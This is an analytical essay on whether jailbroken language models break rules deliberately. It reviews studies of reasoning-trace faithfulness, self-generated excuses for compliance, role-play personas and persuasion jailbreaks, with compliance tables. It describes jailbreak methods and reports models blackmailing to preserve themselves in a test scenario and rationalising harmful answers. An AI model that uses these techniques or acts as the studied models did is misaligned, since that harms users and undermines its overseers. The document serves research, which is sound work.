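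The hint tests check whether models leave out something that influenced their answer, whereas the doubt about jailbreak traces is whether a reason the model did write down had any influence. Still, the low scores show that we can't assume a trace accurately explains the reply. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the reasoning to get the answer, as in a hard calculation. A model doesn't need such reasoning to refuse a plainly harmful request. A trace can also contain harmful content when the reply is a refusal. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote detailed ways to cheat a drug test in its trace and then refused to give them.

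### When the outcome is settled

If a trace records a real decision, the outcome should remain open for at least part of it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome is often nearly settled before the trace begins. They trained a probe on four open models' activations at the first token of the trace. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it later answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word alone barely predicted the outcome, so the information was in the activations.

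They then cut traces short at various points and sampled eight replies from each. They measured how open the outcome was as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when every reply is the same. After 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. They also looked for places where a trace switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces had any, and 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the reply. This suggests that most of the apparent weighing in a trace doesn't affect the reply.

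In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, although two of their four models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, were the same. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each trace. Replies from the same trace varied much less than replies to the same prompt. Since runs on the same prompt differ only in the tokens sampled, the trace must have affected the outcome for some prompts.

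The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ri and colleagues' probe compares different prompts, many of which are clear enough that the model nearly always responds the same way. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked most closely at prompts where the outcome varied from trace to trace. Ri and colleagues also found that a switch in the trace had a significant effect in a minority of cases, and in those cases it nearly always pushed the reply in the direction the text suggested. We would expect this if the model sometimes acts on the reasons it writes.

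A trace can also affect the reply without providing a reason for it. In a small Llama model trained on another model's traces, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence sometimes determined whether the model complied. Given a request about identity theft, the model complied after an opening that treated the question as its own, and refused after one that described somebody asking it. The two sentences contained almost the same information and no argument for or against helping. GPT-OSS-20B settled on whether to comply more gradually over the trace, which looks more like deliberation, but the models also differed in size and training.

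Activation experiments also show that the trace has some influence of its own. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered a similar small model away from refusing and had it write a new trace. After the steering stopped, that trace alone preserved 48% of the effect.

### Models that supply their own excuse

In role-play jailbreaks, the user provides a character that gives the model an excuse to comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that came up with excuses without any such prompt. Developers had trained these models to reason about mathematics, science or code, on material unrelated to harmful requests. The models answered fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and 60% to 95% after it.

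When a user asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the request gave no hint of this. In other reasoning traces, models suggested that the user was writing a story, was merely curious, or had a legal exception. The researchers searched one set of models' training data for common phrases of this kind and found none, so those models hadn't simply copied the excuses from their reasoning examples.

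In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is partly a product of the definition, because the judge that selected these cases was told to look for a model that understood the harm and rationalized anyway. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, which is better evidence that they could recognize the harm.

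Yong and Bach tested the effect of the excuses in 102 cases by having the model rewrite each one until it produced a sentence that wasn't an excuse. The original excuse raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacement sentence changed each by 0.2 or less. Raising the harm measure again after the excuse often made the model refuse. So these models may represent the request as harmful at first, but as less harmful by the time they have written the excuse and begin to answer. That resembles self-deception more than open defiance.

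However, the excuses were neither necessary nor sufficient for a harmful answer. Only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed an excuse. In the model the researchers studied most closely, the compliance measure was already high at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When they retrained this model with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, but about 37% of its safe replies still followed a trace with an excuse. Excuses seem to make compliance more likely, with the most effect in a model that training has already made inclined to comply.

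### Taking the justification out

The experiment that would separate the two readings is to remove the justification from the trace and see whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) gives a suitable measure. If q is the prompt, r the trace, r′ the trace with one step changed, and a the answer, the influence of that step is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Suppose 90 of 100 continuations give a harmful answer with the justification in place. If 88 still do after it is removed, the influence is about 0.02, and the justification made almost no difference. If only 30 do, the influence is about 1.1, and the justification made a large difference.

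Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on blackmail in *Thought Branches*. In their test scenario, models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. The researchers removed a sentence about the importance of the model's own survival from the trace, let the model continue from there, and kept removing the idea if it came back. This made almost no difference to how often the model resorted to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take such sentences as the motive. Sentences that worked out the plan had a larger effect.

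They also found that replacement sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces had little effect, and models often ignored or overrode them. Replacements that the model generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects. Researchers who edit a jailbreak trace by hand and see the model still comply could therefore easily conclude too soon that the justification did nothing.

Qin and colleagues tried to counter the justifications, but their experiments don't isolate the justifications' effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on 180 examples in which the model notices and rejects the pull to stay in character, and the jailbreak success rate on new cases fell from 25.8% to 8.6%. A model trained on general reasoning about safety rules did almost as well, at 10.9%, so the improvement may have come from practice in refusing. Telling Llama 3.1 8B in the prompt to refute any such justification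 reduced the rate only from 44.3% to 35.5%.

A proper test on role-play traces would need two controls. The first is to reword the justification while keeping its meaning. If rewording changes the answer as much as removal does, the model is reacting to the phrasing, as the small Llama model did with its opening sentences. The second control must account for the prompt, which still tells the model to play Voldemort after the sentence about staying in character is removed from the trace. If the model complied without that sentence, this would show only that writing the reason down made no difference, because the model could be acting on the same reason from the prompt.

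Self-jailbreaking avoids this second problem because the model comes up with the excuse itself. Yong and Bach replaced the excuses with other sentences, but they compared only the internal measures before and after. To complete the experiment, someone would need to have the model continue each edited trace to a final answer, then count the refusals.

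## Does a role-play jailbreak free a hidden self or create a character?

Most of the models Qin and colleagues tested were far more likely to give harmful answers as Voldemort than as Superman. This raises the question of what a model is when nobody has given it a role. Many people who trade jailbreaks think that safety training hides a freer self and that the right prompt lets it out. Others think a language model only ever plays characters and has no self behind them. A third view is that training makes one character, the helpful assistant, a stable default, and that a role-play jailbreak displaces it. These views differ on where the rule, and any intention to break it, can be found.

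### The claim that models want to be free

Kevin Zwaan, a hacker at the security company Q-Cyber, told the technology site Techzine that all language models fundamentally want to be free. His evidence is a long conversation with ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 and 5.4 mini) in which it eventually described a longing for freedom and then wrote malware for him.

At first, ChatGPT said that it had no feelings and wasn't alive. Zwaan kept suggesting that its rules must be a strain, and ChatGPT offered to explore that "tension". After he told it to become aware of the tension, it wrote that it felt stuck among its rules. When he said outright that it had always wanted to be free, it agreed that the image was accurate "in this exploration".

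Zwaan raised the idea that ChatGPT lacked freedom before ChatGPT did. A model that tends to agree with whatever its user repeatedly suggests would have produced much the same transcript, and Techzine itself attributes much of the shift to these models' reluctance to contradict users. A fairer test would add an equally long conversation in which the user suggests that the model loves its rules. If the model agreed with that too, the transcripts would only be evidence that it tends to agree with users.

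The best point in Zwaan's favour is that ChatGPT later began proposing the next steps itself. But by then the conversation read like a story about a machine awakening, and the model was likely to continue that story. Such stories are common in the text that models learn from. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, describe starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Rogue AIs in thought experiments often have this goal, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged it. A confessed longing for freedom could also come from writing about AI in the training text.

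In an earlier case, also covered by Techzine, Zwaan spent about eight hours and wrote about 19,000 words getting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cooperate. He could bring the "freed" Claude back in a new session by supplying the whole conversation again, so that particular character depended on the text. A defender of the hidden self could reply that the text brings out something already in the weights.

If a role-play jailbreak frees a hidden self, that self should sometimes appear when the assistant character fails and nobody has suggested a replacement. Marks and colleagues describe such failures. When users asked a chat model to repeat one word many times, the output broke down into text resembling its pretraining data. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat template, it continued the request as if it were part of a programming file. In both cases the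 output resembled ordinary documents and showed no sign of a freer personality.

### Characters with no self behind them

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing a chatbot as playing a role. We can then use everyday words such as "wants" and "believes" for the character without attributing to the model human traits it lacks.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model's role-play to the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model can play without choosing an object, as long as its answers are consistent. Each answer rules out some objects. If the model finally names one, it fits the earlier answers, but running that last step again might produce a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the model likewise never commits to one character,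 and that the conversation narrows the range of characters that could be speaking. On this account, a role-play jailbreak narrows the range to characters who would comply. Ackles and Whitson adopt this view when they reject describing jailbreaks as liberation.

Shanahan and colleagues add that they don't mean to imply that a model explicitly represents these characters internally. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gives evidence that models can represent at least some features of a likely speaker. He invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels showing which type of author wrote each article.

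To predict the next statement well, the network has to work out who is writing. Suppose the two sets don't overlap, and type O draws from both equally. Before any text, each type has a probability of 1/3. If the first five statements all come from the A set, type B is impossible, and type O would have produced such a run only one time in 32:

P(type A | five A statements) = 1 / (1 + 1/32) ≈ 0.97

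A simple classifier that read the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author type 98% of the time, about as often as an ideal guesser would under these assumptions. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it generated type A statements 89% of the time. So the network had learned to infer the author's type, and that inference affected what it wrote next.

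Andreas describes a similar result from a network that other researchers trained on 82 million product reviews. One number inside the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and holding that number high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews.

He concludes that the encyclopedia network as a whole is clearly not an agent that intends to communicate anything, because its articles contradict one another. It only imitates particular authors who have beliefs. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues uses the same arithmetic, treating a prompt as evidence about which source produced the text. On this view, a jailbroken model infers a speaker who would answer the request and continues as that speaker.

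These networks were small, though, and no developer had trained them to write as one particular author by default. A chat model, by contrast, answers as an assistant unless something in the text changes that.

### The assistant as the default character

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one, called the Assistant. In their account, users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves.

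Part of their evidence comes from models that researchers trained to slip insecure code into answers to simple programming tasks. The models also began to express wishes to harm people. This makes sense if training changes the model's character, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. It has no obvious explanation if training teaches only narrow habits. The broader change disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, since writing bad code on request is little evidence of a malicious character.

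In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in character. Then they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

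In all three models, roles such as analyst and reviewer were at one end of this direction, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant replies were very close to the analyst end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average across the roles, the same method other researchers used to find refusal directions.

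They also added this direction to two models that had only been pretrained. The models became more likely to continue sentences about their own purpose as a therapist or consultant would, and less likely to mention religion. Helpful characters were therefore among those available before safety training. This weakens the idea that a jailbreak frees a hidden self, because the assistant character seems to be no less original to the model than the rebellious one.

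The researchers next tried 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate significantly. Most of the improved replies weren't refusals. For example, a model playing an extremist who wanted to disrupt polluting businesses suggested boycotts instead of the vandalism it had suggested before. The axis therefore seems to capture more than an inclination to refuse.

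A constant push can distort ordinary replies, so Lu and colleagues also tested "activation capping", which acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along the axis. If τ is 5, the formula raises a value of 2 to 5 and leaves a value of 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ordinary ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kind of prompts, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

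Moving away from the assistant therefore helps cause these jailbreaks, but it isn't the only cause, because at least 40% of the harmful answers remained with the cap in place. In Qwen, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance along the axis doesn't measure how wicked a character is.

None of the three models was among the most advanced, and none wrote a reasoning trace in these tests. Lu and colleagues also warn that a single linear direction probably misses part of the assistant character.

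### From assistant to broker and back

Lu and colleagues tracked one jailbroken conversation with Qwen turn by turn. The user's first message told the model to be an information broker who helps people trade on inside knowledge. As the model answered requests for unethical information, its position dropped far below the usual assistant range. In Andreas's terms, a broker was now the likely speaker of the text, and the model continued as one.

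When the user then asked about the broker's background, the model had to invent a life story and moved further from the assistant. It moved back when the user asked how a hobby investor should research shares, the sort of question assistants answer all the time. After enough such explanations, it had returned to the normal range. The user then asked about getting a false passport, and Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

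If a jailbreak freed a hidden self, that self would have little reason to return to confinement when a user asked for investment advice, whereas a model that keeps inferring the speaker from the text would change back. The wider data are consistent with the second explanation. Across thousands of conversation turns, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, though they note that users write each message in response to what came before.

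The same study may explain the style of Zwaan's transcripts. Conversations in which users pressed a model to reflect on its own nature drifted away from the assistant character without any jailbreak. In one, Qwen first wrote that it was not aware in the way the user was, but the user kept insisting that something more was happening, and Qwen ended up praising the user as a pioneer of a new kind of mind. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the assistant end, the models produced mystical, poetic prose. ChatGPT's replies to Zwaan about "resonance" and wanting to shine read much the same way. Nobody has published ChatGPT's activations from that conversation, so this is only a resemblance, but it suggests that models tend to sound mystical when they leave their default character.

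### Why models make poor villains

If a role-play prompt fully replaced the assistant, a model should play a villain as well as it plays a hero. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of the four moral levels that Qin and colleagues also used. The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. A language model then judged the performance, starting from 5 points and deducting for lapses in character, with a small allowance for longer dialogues. The average scores were:

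| Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |

The models did worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation, which they often replaced with open anger. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming fantasy rulers but had them shout at each other instead of trying to outwit each other. One of them also gave away the location of an important key, which a schemer would have kept secret. Yi and colleagues think safety training suppresses these traits even when the setting is plainly fictional. On the persona selection model, this would mean the assistant's honesty and helpfulness persist while it plays a role.

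Their evidence for the role of safety training is indirect, because they didn't test pretrained models that lacked it. Models may instead play villains poorly because clever deceit is harder to write than kindness. The researchers point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked low as villains despite ranking high as chatbots. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower as villains, so the ranking doesn't closely match how strict each model's safety training is.

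A model can play a villain unconvincingly and still give harmful answers. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, most models playing villains gave harmful answers to more than half of the tasks. The two studies used different prompts and measured different things, but in both the largest change came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Models playing egoists were much more likely to help with harm and less convincing in their roles.

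Both results would make sense if the prompt only partly displaced the assistant. A jailbroken model playing Voldemort answers a stranger's technical question clearly and in full, as an assistant would, although Voldemort in a novel would have no reason to. The prompt may remove the assistant's caution but leave its habit of serving the user largely intact, so that the output comes from a helpful assistant playing a character.

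### Where an intention could sit

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where agency in a language model might come from. They define agency, roughly, as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, in which the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. At the other extreme is the "operating system" view, in which the network runs characters as a computer runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters.

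Of the serious views, the shoggoth view is the closest to Zwaan's claim, and one experiment gives it some support. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss decided whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a harmless probability exercise or a task that would help poison a city. They cut the message off before the result and had the model continue the user's words. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model typically gave about even odds.

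The preference for the harmless task showed up even though the assistant wasn't speaking, so it might belong to the network. The researchers also suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into whatever text the model produces. If the preference is a sign of something beneath the character, it shares the assistant's dislike of harmful work, and a jailbreak wouldn't be releasing it.

If instead only characters have intentions, a role-play jailbreak may involve no rule-breaker. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel case of deception, in which a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The product misleads its users, but neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened and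 Alice never answers. Similarly, a jailbreak may switch the model from the assistant, which has the rule, to a character that never had it.

This argument works only if the new character completely replaces the assistant. Marks and colleagues also consider an "actor" view, in which one character plays another. A faithful actor keeps to the part, while an unfaithful one playing Hamlet might use the role to call for higher pay for actors. If the assistant is playing the broker, it may still hold the rule that the broker's words break. The villain results give this view some support, although a few of the assistant's habits could survive even if the complete character did not.

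A character can have an intention only if it has a mind, and philosophers disagree about whether such characters do. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) uses "illusionism" for the view that these characters don't exist and so can't believe or want anything. If illusionists are right, and the network has no goals either, the only intention in a jailbreak is the user's. The paper defends "realism", the view that the character in a conversation has a mind, but leaves open whether that mind is conscious. A realist could say that the broker intends to help with insider trading, but the broker wouldn't be defying the developer unless it also recognized the developer's rule as applying to it.

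Shanahan is more cautious than either. In *Large Language Models*, a short summary of his work, he recommends describing these systems as role-playing for now, but expects that further additions to them could gradually justify saying more literally that they have beliefs.

### Is "only playing a role" an excuse?

Critics of the role-play account object that playing a role doesn't excuse output with real effects, since malware written in character runs like any other malware. Shanahan and colleagues agree about the danger. In a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes on her blog, they warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. The risk grows when the chatbot can send messages or spend money.

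The objection is right about harm, and that is a good reason for developers to block harmful answers whoever seems to be speaking. But harm isn't evidence of intent. If an actor wounds someone on stage with a loaded pistol that he believed held blanks, he didn't mean to cause the injury. If he knew it was loaded and fired because the script told him to, he shot someone deliberately, and the role is no defence. His intent depends on what he knew, whatever his character was supposed to believe.

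It is unclear whether anything in a language model corresponds to the actor. The best candidate is the assistant character, if enough of it remains during the role. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a role-play wrapper left the harm signal mostly intact at the request but weak where the reply began, which would fit an assistant character that fades as the answer starts. They didn't measure the Assistant Axis, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure the harm signal. Measuring both in the same jailbroken replies would help test the comparison with a knowing actor. That comparison would be much harder to dismiss if the assistant character and the harm signal both stayed strong while the model wrote the forbidden answer.

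## Does yielding to persuasion show that a model responds to reasons?

Many people argue with the model rather than give it a character to play. They claim a professional need, flatter it or say that everybody asks for the same thing. A model that refuses the bare request will often answer when it comes with an argument. A person who did that would normally be responding to a reason, and deliberate rule-breaking seems to require at least the ability to respond to reasons.

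### Fischer and Ravizza's test

Many philosophers think free action depends on responding to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a leading account, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, people control what they do if they would have done something else given a sufficient reason. A compulsive hand-washer who would keep washing no matter what anyone told him lacks this control.

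Taken literally, that condition gives the wrong answer in some odd cases. Suppose Frank Zappa is happily playing the banjo, and a demon would make him continue if he showed any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to switch to the guitar, he would still end up playing the banjo. But nobody asks and the demon does nothing, so Zappa seems to be playing of his own free will. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the "mechanism", meaning whatever in Zappa actually produced the playing. Without the demon, that mechanism would have led him to switch to the guitar if Hendrix had asked. They call this guidance control, and Zappa can have it even though he couldn't have done anything else.

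The mechanism also has to respond to an appropriate range of reasons. A guard who opened the safe for anyone wearing a hat would change his behaviour with the circumstances, but we wouldn't say he was responding to reasons.

A model that yields to a persuasion jailbreak seems to pass the basic test for responding to reasons. It refuses the request without the argument and answers it with the argument, and the mechanism is the same in both cases in the sense that the model's weights don't change. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) treats this ability to adjust to new information or reasons as a critical part of moral responsibility, and counts it in favour of moral agency in language models.

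Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that reasons don't guide a model's outputs. A reasoning model may write several explanations and select the most frequent one, but in his view it doesn't understand them as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects. He is right that picking the most frequent answer isn't weighing reasons. But describing how software picks each token doesn't tell us what the model's activations represent. Keshet also holds that a model's words have meaning only for the people who read them. If so, no experiment on persuasion could show that a model responds to reasons, though experiments can still test whether its behaviour changes in the way that reasons would require.

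Critics of Fischer and Ravizza object that a brainwasher could implant a reasons-responsive mechanism, and we might then doubt that the victim acts freely. The same worry applies to a model, because its developer instilled its tendencies through training. But it applies equally to the model's refusals, and it is more about whether we can hold the model responsible than about whether the model responds to reasons.

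### Forty ways of asking

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of persuasion as a jailbreaking method. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical argument, expert endorsement, compliments, threats and false information. They trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using each technique, and used it to turn 42 requests into 33,600 prompts.

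GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests when they were stated plainly. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories of harm. Threats were generally less effective. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked very well for requests involving practising law without a licence and less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern.

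In a second experiment, the researchers tried all 40 techniques up to ten times on each of 50 requests, for a maximum of 400 attempts per request. Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave harmful answers to at least 92% of the requests, though with so many attempts, that figure reflects persistence as well as persuasion. Claude 1 and Claude 2 gave no harmful answers in three rounds of the same techniques.

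Yielding to logic more than to threats doesn't by itself show that a model weighs reasons, because the rewriting changed more than the reasons. For example, one prompt about homemade explosives asked only for a general description of the chemistry, which is a milder request. We can't tell how much the persuasion contributed without a comparison prompt that made the same request in a similar way but left out the persuasion.

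### Experiments with matched prompts

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) added that comparison. They tested seven principles of persuasion that Robert Cialdini, a psychologist on the team, had identified in people. For each principle, they wrote a pair of prompts matched in length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for instance, the user says that someone promised the model would help. That person is a famous AI developer in one prompt and someone who knows nothing about AI in the other.

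The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, the persuasive prompts raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell to about 28 percentage points.

Neither of the original requests is very harmful. An insult that the user asked for is unlikely to hurt anyone, and lidocaine is in common medical use. In 2026 the team repeated the experiment with more tightly regulated substances, including a steroid, an opioid and a chemical used in making illegal drugs. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. These are the compliance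 rates without and with each principle in the two studies:

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini | Six substances, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: an expert backs or makes the request | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment: the model first grants a smaller request | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
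| Reciprocity: the user does the model a favour | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity: time is running out | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof: other people do it | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity: the user and model share an identity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| All principles | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

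The newer models' compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes these rates as compliance "in some capacity", so the rates seem to include partial answers that left out key quantities or temperatures. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so we can't infer from the 16-point increase how well persuasion would work on a request that models almost never answer, such as one about a nerve agent.

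The wording of the comparison prompts also had a large effect. For lidocaine, compliance without persuasion ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. In the newer study's published example for commitment, the comparison prompt is the plain question, and models complied with that version 47% of the time. They complied with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity between 26% and 45% of the time. If the example is typical, these four kinds of persuasion worked less well than asking the plain question. Details such as an invented scene with a stranger may have made the models more cautious, and persuasion may have offset only part of the resulting drop in compliance.

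### Human text, approval and sycophancy

Meincke and colleagues think training is the most plausible explanation for why persuasion works on models, though they don't claim to know. In the text that models learn from, people defer to experts, return favours and treat members of their own group more leniently. A model trained to predict this text learns that agreement often follows a mention of an expert, a favour or a shared group. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which strengthens the tendency to agree. None of this requires the model to consider whether the expert knows anything about the request.

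Two of the researchers told Dolan about a result that fits this explanation. Models were more likely to do something if the prompt cited a survey in which people favoured it, but a survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following a crowd and presumably very few of anyone following a poll of AIs. The result doesn't rule out deliberation, because an agent that weighed reasons might also care more about what people think than what AIs think.

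Training on approval can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear instead of what is accurate. A sycophantic model may praise poor work, agree with a mistaken opinion or abandon a correct answer when the user asks whether it is sure. In 2023 Anthropic researchers reported that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one, and that automated scoring models trained on such raters' judgments sometimes gave the sycophantic reply a higher score. Reinforcement learning based on these preferences makes sycophantic replies more common.

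In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company attributed the change partly to a new reward signal in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' arguments presumably hadn't improved, so the model's greater willingness to agree came from its training.

Sycophancy could explain why a model gives in to a persistent or flattering user. But an approaching deadline neither flatters the user nor expresses an opinion for the model to share, so learned patterns in human text explain the scarcity results better. Training can account for these results without assuming that the model deliberates, but that doesn't settle whether the model responds to reasons, since people also learn when to defer from other people's approval.

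### A jailbreak as coercive control

Ackles and Whitson argue that some jailbreaks exploit approval-seeking in the way an abusive partner exploits attachment. They use Evan Stark's work on domestic abuse to closely read one popular persona prompt, written mainly for Claude models. Stark describes coercive control as a continuing pattern of threats, surveillance, isolation and rules, rather than a series of separate violent acts.

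The prompt gives the model a character who is in love with the user and treats refusal as a betrayal that could end the relationship. Ackles and Whitson find several of Stark's tactics in it, including an imposed identity, constant monitoring and affection used as control. When the model starts to raise a safety concern, the prompt supplies a rebuttal and renews the threat of abandonment, which the model can remove by complying. They conclude that such prompts exploit training's success in making the model attentive to what users want, so making it more attentive to users' needs is not enough to protect it. One remedy they suggest is to let a model compare its values with those of copies in other conversations, much as friends and community help protect a person from an abuser.

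They claim that the exchange re-enacts the structure of coercive control, whether or not the model feels anything. They say nobody has settled whether AI systems are conscious, and they make no claim about the model's internal state, experience or moral standing.

This makes the reading hard to dismiss by doubting that machines have minds, but it also limits what we can learn from it about intent. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint acts deliberately and for an excellent reason, but we excuse her because of the threat. To apply the same reasoning to the model, we would need to know whether the threat of abandonment works on it as a reason, which Ackles and Whitson leave open.

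They also acknowledge that a close reading of a single prompt won't generalize to all jailbreaks. They use Stark's categories to interpret the prompt and don't measure how much each tactic contributes. The prompt also contains scripted reasoning and worked examples of compliance, which might be effective without the romance. Its creator calls the relationship fundamental to the jailbreak's success, but his newer prompts for Claude Opus 5.5 use forged policy text instead. A direct test would remove the love story and the threats, keep everything else, and compare the success rates.

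### Good reasons, bad reasons and nonsense

If persuasion works by giving models reasons, then relevant reasons should work best, irrelevant ones should do little, and nonsense should do nothing.

Irrelevant considerations clearly affect compliance. In the newer study's unity example, the person asking for the synthesis is the character's sister instead of a stranger. In the reciprocity example, the user has copied out notes by hand instead of photographing them. Neither detail makes the instructions safer to give, yet compliance rose by 22 points for unity and 7 for reciprocity.

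A consideration that a model was really weighing should also have a fairly consistent influence on similar decisions. We can check this for the authority prompts by comparing the odds of compliance, p/(1 − p), with and without the famous developer:

lidocaine: (0.952/0.048) / (0.047/0.953) ≈ 400

insult: (0.724/0.276) / (0.319/0.681) ≈ 5.6

His promise that the model would help multiplied the odds of compliance by about 400 for lidocaine and by less than 6 for the insult, though it seems about equally relevant to both requests. He is an expert on AI, not chemistry, so if anything his word should count for less with the drug. This is only one comparison, and the wording of the two requests differed slightly, so it is suggestive at best.

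Nonsense can also jailbreak a model. Zeng and colleagues compared persuasion with mostly meaningless adversarial suffixes. On GPT-3.5, both methods succeeded with 86% of requests. On GPT-4, persuasion succeeded with 88% and suffixes with none, which seems to support the view that reasons matter. However, the researchers had built the suffixes on open models, and they suspect that OpenAI had already strengthened GPT-4 against them. The GPT-3.5 result alone shows that a high success rate isn't itself evidence of reasoning.

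A good reason should also persuade when it is reworded. When Zeng and colleagues tested automatic paraphrasing as a defence against persuasive prompts that had succeeded, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 and from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. Some fall was likely because the prompts had already succeeded in their original wording, and a paraphrase can make the harmful purpose plainer. But Llama 2 seems to have depended heavily on the particular phrasing. GPT-4 still complied more often, as we would expect if it responded more to meaning.

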